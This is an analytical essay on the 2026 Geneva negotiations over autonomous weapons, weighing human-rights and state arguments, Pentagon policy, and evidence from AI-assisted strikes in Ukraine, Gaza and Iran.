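Human Rights Watch wants the treaty to apply in all circumstances, including peacetime policing, so *A Hazard to Human Rights* prefers the phrase "use of force", which covers both war and law enforcement. A text that refers only to humanitarian law leaves out law enforcement.

Humanitarian law allows a soldier to shoot an enemy combatant who poses no immediate threat, but a police officer may not treat a suspect that way. *A Hazard to Human Rights* draws on UN standards from 1979 and 1990 to set out three tests for lethal force by police: it must be necessary, proportionate to the threat, and a last resort to protect life. Proportionality here also differs from the rule in war, because a police officer compares the force used with the danger posed by the person they are facing.

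The rules of humanitarian law therefore do not address what matters most in policing. A system could recognise armed men and spare bystanders very well, as the rules of distinction and proportionality in war require, and still be unable to judge whether an armed man in a city street is about to shoot or surrender, or whether an officer could persuade him to put the gun down.

The report argues that autonomous weapons would have trouble with all three tests. They might misread a tone of voice or a facial expression, and they could not negotiate. Their presence might even make people seem threatening, because someone unsure how to behave in front of an armed machine may show fear, which the machine could mistake for aggression.

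Protests are the report's most developed example. Peaceful demonstrators may push and shove, cover their faces or carry mock weapons, and violent counter-protesters may attack a peaceful march. An autonomous weapons system would have to work out who started a fight and who was acting in self-defence. The report adds that people might stay away from demonstrations if they thought their government could deploy such weapons, even if it never did.

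Police systems could also make more mistakes about some groups than others. The report cites a study of three commercial AI programs that classified people's gender from their faces. All three misclassified no more than 0.8 per cent of light-skinned men, but one misclassified more than 20 per cent of darker-skinned women and the other two more than 34 per cent. In another test, a model that a weapon could use would have applied force to someone travelling backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that wheelchairs would move forward. Training it on more data only increased its confidence in that prediction. Neither example involved a weapon, so they show how such errors can arise but not how often a police system would make them.

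The report's summary makes a stronger claim than its detailed chapters, concluding that force by autonomous weapons "would be arbitrary and unlawful". The chapter on the right to life says only that a system "might" miss important clues, "at least at this point", and that it "seems unlikely" one could ever read people as well as a human does. These are forecasts about technology, and better technology would weaken them. They support strict limits on police use better than they support the claim that every such use must be illegal, so the organisation needs the argument from dignity to justify an absolute ban.

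The narrower text matters less on the battlefield, by the report's own reasoning. The right to life continues to apply in war, but humanitarian law determines which killings count as arbitrary, so adding human rights law would seldom change whether a particular attack on a combatant was lawful. It would add duties before and after the attack. The report argues that training the weapons would probably require mass surveillance, which would violate the right to privacy.

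The right to a remedy obliges states to investigate unlawful attacks, prosecute serious violations and provide reparations to victims. According to the report, autonomous weapons would obstruct this. A commander is normally responsible for a subordinate's crime if he knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. But someone who deploys an unpredictable weapon may be unable to foresee what it will do, and nobody can punish a machine. Victims could try to sue the manufacturer, but in the United States immunity rules protect many defence contractors. This is the reasoning behind Coyle's phrase "less accountability".

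The case on border control is weaker. In *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), the International Human Rights Clinic's press release for the report, Docherty said that use of the weapons would extend to "law enforcement operations, border control, and other circumstances". The report deals with borders mainly in an appendix, which cites a 2020 call by E. Tendayi Achiume, then the UN's special rapporteur on racism, for states to address the disproportionate effects that such weapons could have on refugees, migrants and asylum seekers. The June 2026 briefing mentions "Roborder", a European Union project to protect borders with swarms of drones, but does not describe the drones as armed. The report's examples of drones over protests, in France, Hong Kong and the Occupied Palestinian Territory, involve surveillance, not weapons. Human Rights Watch has good reasons to expect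 that military technology will spread to police and border guards, but these examples do not show that autonomous weapons have already done so.

Human rights law applies whether or not the Geneva text mentions it, so the September cut did not make police use of autonomous weapons lawful. In 2020 the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, stated that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons against people at an assembly. But the narrower text removes a starting point for detailed rules on how states should test, restrict or prohibit such weapons outside war.

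Even the wider wording might not have produced those rules in Geneva. In 2021 Coyle, then at Amnesty International, told Fortune that police use fell outside the mandate of the Geneva talks (Fortune China, 2021). Human Rights Watch (2024) later argued that work under the General Assembly would leave more room for ethics and human rights law, which it said earlier discussions had overlooked. *A Hazard to Human Rights* also called for negotiations in a forum that decides by vote.

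Human Rights Watch asked the Review Conference for a mandate in September 2026, even though its own staff had considered that route poorly suited to addressing the use of autonomous weapons in policing. It may have decided that a treaty limited to war was better than none. To meet the group's full list of demands, states would still have to write law enforcement explicitly into that treaty or negotiate a second agreement elsewhere.

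## The governments that cut the text and those that defend the compromise

Human Rights Watch wants the Geneva text to lead to new law. Russia, the United States and Türkiye say that armed forces already have the law they need, and they spent the last week of the talks trying to keep the text within that law. The United Kingdom, China and the chair, Robert in den Bosch, defended the outcome on different grounds, putting more weight on having a text that the military powers accept. Austria also joined the consensus but thought much less of the result.

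### Why Russia and the United States say existing law is enough

In the week after the adoption, Russia's delegate told the Review Conference's preparatory committee that international law applies fully to weapons that use artificial intelligence, and that Russia saw no convincing arguments for "any preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions", according to the United Nations transcript. The delegate also said that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can significantly reduce harm. Russia regards human control as an important way of complying with humanitarian law, but thinks that states should choose the "specific forms and methods" of that control for themselves.

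This is a serious argument. Humanitarian law mostly regulates what an attack does to people and objects, so it covers weapons that nobody had thought of when states wrote it. A commander who sends out a drone that cannot tell a soldier from a farmer already breaks the rule of distinction. A further ban would mainly affect weapons that commanders could otherwise use lawfully. If some of those are more precise than the artillery they would replace, banning them could lead to more civilian deaths. Russia offered no evidence in its statement that they are more precise.

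The part about states choosing their own form of control is the weakest. Without a shared standard, other states cannot judge whether a particular weapon is under adequate control. Russia has also been less enthusiastic about human control in the past. Hiebert (2026), in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, quotes a Russian diplomat who told a UN debate in May 2023 that human control was the priority for many delegations but Russia's priorities were "somewhat different".

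Washington wants a similar outcome. In *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, published by Reuters on the last day of the talks, Le Poidevin (2026) cites a senior diplomat who said the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States favoured something closer to guidelines than to a binding treaty, and had the support of Russia, India and Türkiye. Two diplomats said Washington had formally asked at least six countries to back its position on the draft. One of the diplomats took this as a sign that the Americans were trying to reach consensus.

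In the conference room, the American delegation presented its objections as a matter of legal accuracy. According to the United Nations transcript for the morning of 3 September, it judged the revised draft by three tests that Switzerland had proposed. It thought the draft did well on two, because it combined prohibitions with regulation and gave states a robust enough basis for further work. The remaining test was whether the text was legally sound. The Americans wanted the text to state legal principles correctly and to make clear when it was describing something other than law.

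Governments have reason to take such care even though the document binds nobody. States can acquire legal obligations through custom as well as through treaties, if they consistently act in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. A text in which governments agree that states "must" do something could later serve as evidence of that belief. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye raised this problem on the first day of the session and said that most of the obligations under discussion had not reached the threshold for customary law.

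Türkiye's concern was realistic, since Ukraine hoped for the effect that Türkiye wanted to prevent. According to the United Nations transcript, Ukraine's delegate argued on 2 September that reviewing new weapons was an emerging standard of international law, and that adopting the draft's paragraph on reviews might help to develop that standard, "regardless of the instrument in which it is reflected".

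The United States has opposed international rules in votes as well as in drafting. In November 2025 it voted against a General Assembly committee's resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one the year before. The resolution encouraged states to address the risks and opportunities of military AI and arranged a three-day exchange of views. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the US explanation that the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over a critical technology. The resolution passed by 166 votes to 5, with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voting against.

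The United States nevertheless stayed in the Geneva talks and later asked for more. A likely reason is that no proposal can pass there without its agreement, whereas in New York it can lose by 161 votes.

### The clauses in dispute

The longest-running legal argument concerned weapons reviews. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, members that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon must determine at that stage whether international law would prohibit its use. The Geneva draft repeated that list of stages. Türkiye and the United States do not belong to the protocol, and Türkiye said it could not accept wording taken from a treaty it had not joined.

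According to the United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 3 September, the American delegate suggested deleting "must", so that the sentence would refer to states' existing legal duties without adding a new one. Türkiye wanted the words "as appropriate" restored. Panama replied that the opening of the paragraph already limited it to each state's obligations under applicable law, so "must" could stay. Ukraine had said the day before that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures, while some members have none.

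The United States was firmer about weapons that a state modifies after their first review. Its delegate said it "cannot accept" the sub-paragraph requiring another review. The United Kingdom pointed out a flaw in the drafting. Under the text, states would assess whether the modification itself complied with humanitarian law, when it would be more useful to assess whether the modified weapon can still be used lawfully.

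Other delegations tried to keep the requirement. The United Kingdom had proposed on 2 September that only changes with a "material impact" on targeting functions or expected effects should lead to a new review. Brazil, which called the paragraph "absolutely central", recalled that the United States had itself suggested alternative wording. Brazil saw an advantage in referring to substantial changes in the circumstances in which a weapon can be used lawfully. Delegates therefore had at least two possible solutions before the requirement disappeared from the text. The later American explanation that the group ran out of time is plausible for the last evening, but the group had to settle more than the wording.

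Russia and the United States disagreed over one paragraph. The draft the secretariat circulated on 7 July stated that humanitarian law applies "regardless of the technology used", but In den Bosch removed those words in his 3 September revision. Russia asked for them back. The American delegate explained that some rules do depend on technology, such as the convention's own protocols on mines, booby traps and incendiary weapons. Russia replied that technology may affect how the law applies to a weapon, but not whether it applies. The United States offered to say that the law "includes rules" that apply whatever technology an attacker uses, and Russia suggested that the two delegations discuss it privately.

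The American examples count against the view that general rules are always enough. States wrote those protocols because they wanted specific rules for particular weapons, even though distinction and proportionality already applied to those weapons. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons are also asking for specific rules.

Russia's main request on the prohibitions was to replace the draft's statement that "it is prohibited in all circumstances to use" certain weapons with one that they "must not be used". It described the change as purely stylistic. Norway agreed that the two versions meant more or less the same, but wanted to keep the word "prohibited" because it expressed the two-tier approach more clearly. Switzerland added that the convention's preamble uses the same language. The United States accepted the substance of the draft paragraph and asked only to replace "which" with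 "that".

Russia seems to have got the change it wanted, since Türkiye listed the paragraph on Friday among those phrased with "must". But the change probably made little difference, because France still found "clear prohibitions" in the final report.

Russia proposed an addition as well as deletions. It wanted the next paragraph, on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, to include a passage that the expert group had agreed in 2019. That passage says states must consider the risk of civilian casualties, and precautions to reduce it, when they design, test and deploy the weapons. It also mentions unintended engagements, loss of control and acquisition by terrorists. This would have been a weak safeguard, because a state can consider a risk and then accept it.

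A broader alliance formed over the definition. On the opening day the United States proposed limiting the definition to weapons that engage targets "with lethal force". Russia suggested "causing death to a person", and China wanted to specify that the weapons are designed to kill people. Russia argued that the group's mandate covered only lethal systems, so a definition that included damage to objects alone would exceed it.

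Norway convincingly answered that, under the Russian wording, nobody could know whether a weapon met the definition until somebody had fired it and seen the result. A test based on design would cover only weapons intended for use against people, and a government's intention is hard to prove. Norway pointed out that most weapons are built to produce a physical effect that armed forces can use for different purposes.

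By Thursday the text apparently read "with force". A delegate from Nottingham University asked the group to delete those words, while Greece regretted that "lethal force" was missing. The three military powers had not got the wording they wanted on this point when the last full day began.

### Türkiye's reading of the text

On Monday, Türkiye asked for a clause stating that the elements did not create, alter or expand any legal obligations. It said that such a clause would reduce the need for governments to add long national statements. On Friday afternoon, a few hours before the adoption, Türkiye instead put its interpretation on record in a statement preserved in the United Nations transcript.

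Türkiye said that the elements create no new legal obligations, and that every "must" applies to a state only to the extent of its existing duties. It said that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" (international humanitarian law) and do not require constant, direct human control during every phase of a weapon's use. It also rejected any reading that would require governments to share source code, training data or other proprietary technology.

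Much of this was uncontroversial. In den Bosch had told delegates on the first day that they were not making a legally binding instrument, and he agreed to include the Turkish statement in the record. The statement does not change the report, and other governments can still read the text differently.

However, the sentence about new standards does not settle the old dispute between Austria and the United States over whether existing law already requires human control. Governments on both sides could accept the same paragraph.

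Türkiye went further, repeating its long-standing view that the group's work should not "constitute the basis for a legally binding instrument". Human Rights Watch and Austria valued the report because they thought it could be that basis. Earlier in the same statement, Türkiye had called the elements "a solid basis" for work under a future mandate. It was willing to keep discussing them but did not want the discussion to end in a treaty.

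### The Pentagon's own rules

The US Department of Defense already has detailed rules for developing, testing and using autonomous weapons. It issued them in 2012 as Directive 3000.09 and revised them on 25 January 2023. Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic reviewed the new version. They acknowledged that the United States had been the first country to publish such a detailed policy, but judged the 2023 directive an "inadequate response" to the risks.

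Its central requirement is that a weapon's design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. Senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it is fielded. The weapon must complete its attacks within the period its commander intended, and the 2023 version added geographic limits, which Human Rights Watch welcomed.

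The directive also requires a review when changes to a weapon's algorithms, mission, environment or targets make it substantially different from the version officials approved. The American delegation refused a similar requirement in Geneva, although that one concerned compliance with humanitarian law, while the directive calls for approval by senior officials. The Pentagon evidently considers it practical to re-examine modified weapons. Washington seems willing to follow such a procedure as its own policy, but not to let other states describe it as an obligation for everyone.

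A flexible word like "appropriate" makes sense because a single fixed level of human involvement would not suit every case. The crew of a ship under missile attack has seconds to react and few civilians nearby, whereas someone sending a weapon to search a town has more time and much more to consider. Human Rights Watch objects that the directive does not explain what level is appropriate or who decides.

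The flexible standard is harder to trust because outsiders can see very little of how officials apply it. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report, which found that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When civil society groups asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual systems. High-level officials can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", when the pressure to use an unproven weapon is likely to be greatest.

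The directive does not ban any category of autonomous weapon, including those that target people. It applies only to the Department of Defense, so it does not cover police forces, border agencies or the CIA, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones.

Some of the other criticisms are less persuasive. The 2012 version required procedures to "ensure" that systems were robust enough to minimise failures, while the 2023 version refers to testing that provides "sufficient confidence". Human Rights Watch is right that the newer wording is weaker, but it may be more accurate, because no series of tests can guarantee how complex software will behave in a war.

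The revision also removed several references to "control". A Pentagon official explained that the word had raised questions about what it meant and how it differed from "judgment". Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers both the mental decision and the physical ability to stop a weapon. According to its review, American delegates had repeatedly objected to the word in international meetings.

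This history makes the final Geneva report look slightly better for campaigners. The United States accepted the phrase "control and human judgement" and the following week praised the paragraphs explaining these concepts as "critical advances in our collective thinking". This was a real concession on vocabulary, though the United States linked both concepts to compliance with existing humanitarian law.

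A government can also change its own policy much more easily than it can leave a treaty. In his January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to military AI, Hiebert reports. Human Rights Watch says the memo apparently dropped the requirement for appropriate human judgment. The provisions described above date from 2023, before the June 2026 order to update the directive, so they are a poor guide to what the Pentagon will require. This is one of the better arguments for an international rule.

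### The case for a text that everyone accepts

In den Bosch called the final report "a monumental result" when he presented it to the preparatory committee. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that it did not reflect any single delegation's preferred outcome and that every government had made difficult concessions. Part of its value was that states with very different armies and legal views had agreed to all of it. He argued that the concessions were "not a loss" because work on the weapons would continue "from a stronger position than we have ever been in".

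The report recommends that the Review Conference consider and endorse the elements, without prejudice to the result of future discussions, and decide by consensus how the group's work should continue. It does not recommend negotiating a treaty, so a government could follow both recommendations and still oppose negotiations. Human Rights Watch and many governments judge the text to be a sufficient foundation for a treaty, but the report does not make that claim.

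The United Kingdom explained most clearly what such an agreement requires of delegations. On the opening day, it asked each of them to "distinguish what is essential from what is preferable" and warned that inflexibility could waste three years of progress. After the adoption, it wanted a new mandate that would build on the report and preserve the consensus, but it did not call for treaty negotiations.

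The British delegation applied this advice to its own proposals. It had asked for the clause on technical properties to keep explainability and drop traceability, but the revised draft of 3 September did the reverse. Chile, Stop Killer Robots and Nottingham University all noticed that "explainable" had gone while "predictable", "reliable" and "traceable" remained. The first of the four words had therefore been cut before the closed final day. The United Kingdom still said on Thursday that the draft had "sensibly addressed" the points raised in the room.

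The United Kingdom also had a substantive reason for liking the change from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement", which disappointed others and which Norway had treated as a major concession. The United Kingdom thought the new order described the law better. In its view, only a human being can exercise judgement or bear legal responsibility, while states impose measures of control on their systems to make sure the systems comply with the law.

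China presented itself as a party to the compromise. On Thursday it said it had made concessions on key aspects of the text and still had unanswered concerns, but was ready to "meet each other halfway". The following week it welcomed the report, supported the "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies" and hoped states would agree on a mutually acceptable mandate.

These statements leave more room for new rules than Russia's do, but they do not commit China to negotiating a treaty. Hiebert describes China's position on autonomous weapons as strategically ambiguous and points out that its armed forces are developing AI that can identify and strike targets.

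Ukraine had made perhaps the best argument for this approach on the opening day, when it said that an instrument will be effective only if states are ready to accept it. A strict treaty that Russia, China and the United States refused to join would not bind three of the armed forces that matter most. A weaker text at least gives other governments a standard to cite when one of those states deploys a weapon that seems not to meet it.

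That advantage depends on the governments meaning roughly the same thing by their agreement, and their statements suggest that they don't. Russia hoped that the Review Conference would endorse the report, yet saw no need for new restrictions. Türkiye accepted the text but said that it set no new standard. Tom Berendsen, the Dutch foreign minister, called the consensus "an important step in the regulation" of these weapons in a post quoted by The Express Tribune. That gives the text too much credit, because it is a step towards regulation only if states follow it with further action.

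The British advice also favours governments that can live without an agreement. They can call many of their demands essential, while governments that badly want a text have to treat most of theirs as preferences. On Thursday afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, Norway called the revised draft a "razor-thin landing zone" and said it would struggle to support anything weaker. Chile warned against further setbacks. The text became weaker over the next day and a half and no state blocked it, so Russia and the United States could reasonably conclude that the other side's limits were negotiable.

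Norway and Chile may still have been right to agree. If they had objected, the expert group would have ended without an agreed set of elements, and opponents of a treaty could have argued that twelve years of discussion had shown the subject was too difficult.

### Austria's reply

Austria spoke directly after the United Kingdom in the preparatory committee and drew a different conclusion from the same events. It said the outcome was "quite below our expectations" and blamed the deletions and last-minute changes. It still considered the agreement on core elements "no minor feat" and a solid basis for the next step. On this point, its position was almost the same as Human Rights Watch's.

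The more important disagreement was about that next step. Austria said that another mandate limited to discussion "will not solve any outstanding issues" from the final week. It wanted the Review Conference to adopt a negotiating mandate and then complete a protocol. It also argued that without common rules, each country would interpret the law differently, which could undermine the law's application. This directly answers Russia's proposal that every state should choose its own form of control.

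Switzerland and South Africa supported Austria's main point. Switzerland said that simply renewing the mandate would not match the urgency of the issue or the progress already made. Panama doubted whether a group that repeated the discussions of the past ten years was worth its cost. If states insisted on such a group, Panama proposed limiting it to five days of meetings.

The United States told the committee that developing an instrument would require even more detailed legal and technical work than before. It suggested a mandate of several years, with more sessions each year and specialist subgroups. It also suggested that states voluntarily exchange information about how they apply humanitarian law to their own autonomous weapons. India liked the idea of comparing national practice and wanted the group to have enough time to "continue deliberations". Russia said the group should remain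 "a forum for discussions".

These proposals would have some value. Governments reveal little about how they test and review autonomous weapons, and sharing their practices might show which safeguards are already common. The expert group has also produced results without a mandate to negotiate. In September it agreed on a description of the weapons, which the American delegation said had "long eluded" the group. Austria's claim that further discussion would solve nothing is therefore too strong.

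It is right about the disputes that mattered most in the final week, though. On the opening day In den Bosch told delegates that their positions were "largely known or even well known". Türkiye had long opposed a binding instrument, and the Americans said they had explained at previous meetings why they objected to reviewing modified weapons. More explanation would be unlikely to change either position. A negotiating mandate would oblige governments to work towards a definite text instead of exchanging views about one, although they would keep the power to object.

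France stood between the two camps. It was ready to negotiate an instrument, and listed the subjects experts still had to work on, including modified weapons, system testing and accountability in practice. But it recognised that other governments might not agree to negotiations, and offered to work on any mandate that could win consensus.

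## Whether weaker rules would mean more civilian deaths

Verity Coyle's prediction of "more civilian harm" depends on a sequence of events, and the September cuts will cost lives only if all of them happen:

1. The September text becomes a treaty, or armed forces come to treat it as the accepted standard.
2. The duties that the expert group deleted stay out of it.
3. Armed forces field weapons that those duties would have stopped or changed.
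4. Those weapons kill or injure civilians who would otherwise have escaped harm.

Weak rules would probably lead to more harm than strict rules that states obeyed, but not necessarily more than having no new rules, because a treaty that merely repeats existing law takes no protection away. Weak rules could make things worse than they are now if they encouraged governments to field weapons they would otherwise have held back. In an advocacy paper of August 2026, the ICRC told governments that new rules would give developers clarity and reduce their legal risks. It had strict rules in mind, but a vague treaty could also reassure a defence ministry that a doubtful system was acceptable.

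### From the text to the battlefield

The September text is still far from a treaty. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, the Review Conference asked states only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding.

The text might still influence armed forces without becoming law. Alexander Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, writes in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that some policymakers favour an incremental approach, valuing political declarations and guidance because these can change behaviour and prepare the ground for later law. If those policymakers are right, the gaps in the September text could also affect how armed forces behave and what later law covers.

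The deleted duties will probably not return if the same governments keep negotiating by consensus. A government that refused the word "traceable" in a non-binding document has even more reason to refuse it in a treaty. Supporters could restore all the duties in a treaty negotiated elsewhere, but Russia and the United States would probably not join it. The duties would then bind mainly the armed forces of governments that already wanted them.

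In Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, Coyle pointed to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, where smaller states created "new norms that major military powers eventually abide by". A treaty can have this effect if allies refuse to handle a weapon or companies stop making it. But Russia has used both weapons in Ukraine, and the United States has supplied Ukraine with both. The precedent is better evidence that treaties gradually change some governments' behaviour than that major powers end up complying.

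It is also uncertain how much the deleted duties would have changed the weapons. The clause on technical properties set no thresholds, so a government could have declared almost any system good enough. Its effect would have been mainly inside armed forces, where a cautious engineer or military lawyer could have cited it when asking for more tests.

In *Designing Lawful Military AI* (2025), the engineer Zena Assaad and the lawyer Jessica Dorsey argue that developers of military AI have often sidelined testing and verification in favour of speed. They think established engineering methods need some adaptation to AI but remain useful. If they are right about current practice, a binding duty to test could change what armies field, at least in countries that take their legal reviews seriously.

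### Why machines might misjudge people, and why they might not

Human Rights Watch expects civilian deaths mainly because sensors measure physical properties, while a person's legal status often depends on behaviour. To a sensor, a farmer carrying a rifle to protect his animals may look much like a fighter without a uniform. A soldier might notice that the farmer is walking with a child, or that he seems frightened and is trying to get out of the way. In the March commentary that made this argument, Human Rights Watch also warned that biased algorithms could put people of colour, women and people with disabilities at greater risk. A low average error rate could hide higher error rates for these groups.

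Assaad and Dorsey give a technical reason for similar doubts. Developers can hardly assemble a dataset that covers every aspect of a battlefield, where the terrain varies and civilians come and go, and simulations cannot fully reproduce these conditions either. A system may therefore do well in trials and then fail in a town that differs from anything in its training data. Blanchard also thinks the technology alone is unlikely to be able to tell civilians from soldiers on modern battlefields.

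The opacity of these systems, Human Rights Watch's third concern, makes such failures harder to correct. If engineers cannot find out why a weapon attacked a bus, they cannot be sure they have fixed the fault. The same fault may be in every copy of the software, whereas a badly trained soldier makes mistakes in one place at a time.

These are good reasons to worry about weapons that target people, especially in towns, but they apply much less to a system that attacks warships at sea. They also don't show how often a particular weapon would make mistakes, or whether it would make more than the soldiers it replaced.

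Russia and other defenders of autonomous weapons argue that these weapons can reduce harm. A machine does not fire out of fear or fatigue, and it can wait longer before attacking because no crew is at risk. Autonomy might also help when jamming cuts a drone's radio link. A remotely piloted drone may then come down on a house, while one that can steer itself may still reach the tank it was meant to hit.

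Assaad and Dorsey call such claims about precision reasonable on the surface, provided that developers follow robust engineering practices. They think developers have not done this. They were writing mostly about decision-support systems, but the same condition applies to autonomous weapons. A government that expects these weapons to spare civilians is assuming that they work reliably where it will use them, so it has little reason to object to a duty to make sure they do.

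To settle the argument, researchers would need to know how many civilians autonomous and human-controlled weapons each kill per strike against similar targets in similar places. The best-known cases from Ukraine are single attacks, which cannot provide such a rate.

### Two drone attacks in Ukraine

Armed forces have often used AI in the final stage of strikes that people planned, according to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). A drone is not an autonomous weapon under the Geneva text if a pilot picks a vehicle and software keeps the drone on course towards it. Blanchard may therefore have been using the term more broadly in stating that autonomous weapons cause "daily battlefield casualties" in Ukraine. Journalists and researchers have described far fewer deaths from drones that selected their own targets.

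*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes what were probably the first autonomous killings by AI. In 2024, a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said AI had identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", he said of the area selected for an attack.

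By that description, the drones did not need to tell civilians from soldiers, as long as whoever chose the area was right that it contained only soldiers. A human decision about where and when to attack protected civilians. Limits on area and duration support such decisions, and the September cuts seem to have left those limits in place.

The second attack killed civilians when a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026) reported for the New York Times that it killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who was fleeing, and two other people. According to The Insider's summary of the newspaper's findings, operators directed the drone towards a particular petrol station, and software selected the target in the last stretch of the flight. The software's developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks.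 The drone failed to get around a building and exploded before it reached the tanks.

This account comes from Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that the forensic analysis found no link to a human operator and that the drone steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. The officials represent a party to the war, but the recovered drone makes the account stronger than testimony alone.

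As far as the published accounts show, the software did not mistake Bubynets for a soldier, but was searching for tanks of gas and hit a wall. A human pilot can also miss a target this way. The attack is therefore not an example of the failure that Human Rights Watch fears most.

The crash better supports the duties on reliability and testing. The system was experimental, and its developers apparently had not made sure it could fly safely between buildings. The August draft called for realistic tests, and a test in a built-up area might have revealed the problem.

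A treaty with such a requirement might still not have saved the three people. Russia has opposed new restrictions, so it might not have joined. Existing law already required the planners to establish that the petrol station was a military objective and to weigh the danger to people nearby. If they ignored those duties, they would probably have ignored a clause about testing too, but better testing could have made a difference if they took the duties seriously and still approved the attack.

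The Geneva definition may not cover this drone, because it makes an exception for a "specific group of targets" that people choose themselves. Russia could argue that its operators chose such a group when they picked the tanks at one petrol station. Other governments could reply that the software still had to find and select a tank. Negotiators would do well to settle this, since the exception might otherwise exclude one of the few documented cases in which such a drone killed civilians.

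Kramer counts the three deaths among those of thousands of Ukrainian civilians, so autonomous weapons have caused a very small share of the known civilian deaths in this war. That share could grow quickly if both sides use more of them, but the evidence so far does not show how quickly, or whether the new drones would add to the deaths or replace other weapons.

### Software that proposes targets in Gaza and Iran

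There is much more evidence on decision-support systems, which the Geneva text does not cover. In Gaza, Israel has used Lavender to identify suspected militants and Gospel to propose buildings and other sites for attack. In Iran, the United States used the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps people choose targets and weapons. People are supposed to approve every strike planned with these systems, but the results may still show what happens when armed forces can find targets much faster.

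CIVICUS Lens's *Killer robots* reports that Israeli intelligence officials put the Lavender system's error rate at around 10 per cent. It also says that early in the war, Israeli policy accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas operative the system identified, and sometimes more than a hundred for a senior commander. These figures come from officials' accounts, not a published test.

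If they are right, the policy endangered more civilians than Lavender's errors did. In attacks on 100 people whom Lavender had identified as junior operatives, ten of the targets would have been the wrong people. But the policy would have accepted between 1,500 and 2,000 civilian deaths in those attacks, even if Lavender had identified everyone correctly. That range is what the policy allowed, and many attacks may have killed fewer people than the limit.

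On the law, Assaad and Dorsey similarly think that Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass a legal review of new weapons, because the main problem is how armed forces use them. The software can produce so many targets that officers come under pressure to rely on unverified results. Even the strongest version of the weapons-review paragraph that states discussed in Geneva would therefore have missed much of the problem in Gaza.

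The US campaign against Iran shows how many targets a military can hit in a short time. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 in less than a week. The White House later counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). That is an average of about 340 a day, far fewer than on the first day, when many of the targets had probably been prepared before the war began.

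The number 1,000 also refers to targets that US forces struck, and it is unclear how many of them Maven had proposed. The Washington Post reported, in an account reprinted in The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), that the military used its most advanced AI to reach that number, but this does not mean that the software found all of the targets.

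Estimates of the speed-up differ widely. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, describes the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but gives no source for the comparison. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, called the campaign nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. The two comparisons cannot measure the same thing, because the United States managed about half as much in 2003 without Maven. The software's biggest effect may be on the number of people needed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

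The worst known mistake of the Iran campaign happened on its first day, when a US cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed at least 155 people, or more than 170 according to Klare. The school had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that it had changed to civilian use.

AI's role in this is uncertain. Klare reports that, according to a preliminary Central Command assessment, the site ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. He also quotes officials who told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and he considers the failure to update the maps the most likely explanation. Both accounts could be partly true, because software that uses an old map will repeat the map's errors, and a faster process leaves less time to notice them.

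Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* mentions a 2024 US strike in Iraq with a clearer official link to AI. The Independent and Airwars, which investigates civilian deaths in war, identified Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed in the strike. He was the first publicly known victim of a strike for which officials had acknowledged AI-assisted targeting. The acknowledgement does not show that he would have survived if people had chosen the target without AI.

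The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported more than 2,000 deaths after three weeks of the Iran war. This total cannot be used to tell whether weaker rules would mean more civilian deaths either, because it does not separate civilians from combatants or AI-assisted strikes from others.

These systems could quite easily become autonomous weapons. In December 2025 the GGE on LAWS described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". Maven can already help a user find a target, choose an aircraft or missile, and order the strike, all on one screen. If the Pentagon let the software complete those steps without human approval, Maven and the weapons connected to it could together meet that definition.

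### What human review can catch

Maven's computer-vision models search video and satellite images and put a yellow box around possible targets. An analyst then checks the label. CSIS argues that this can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. It cites Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, who said that analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Software that gathers the data could give them far more time to analyse it.

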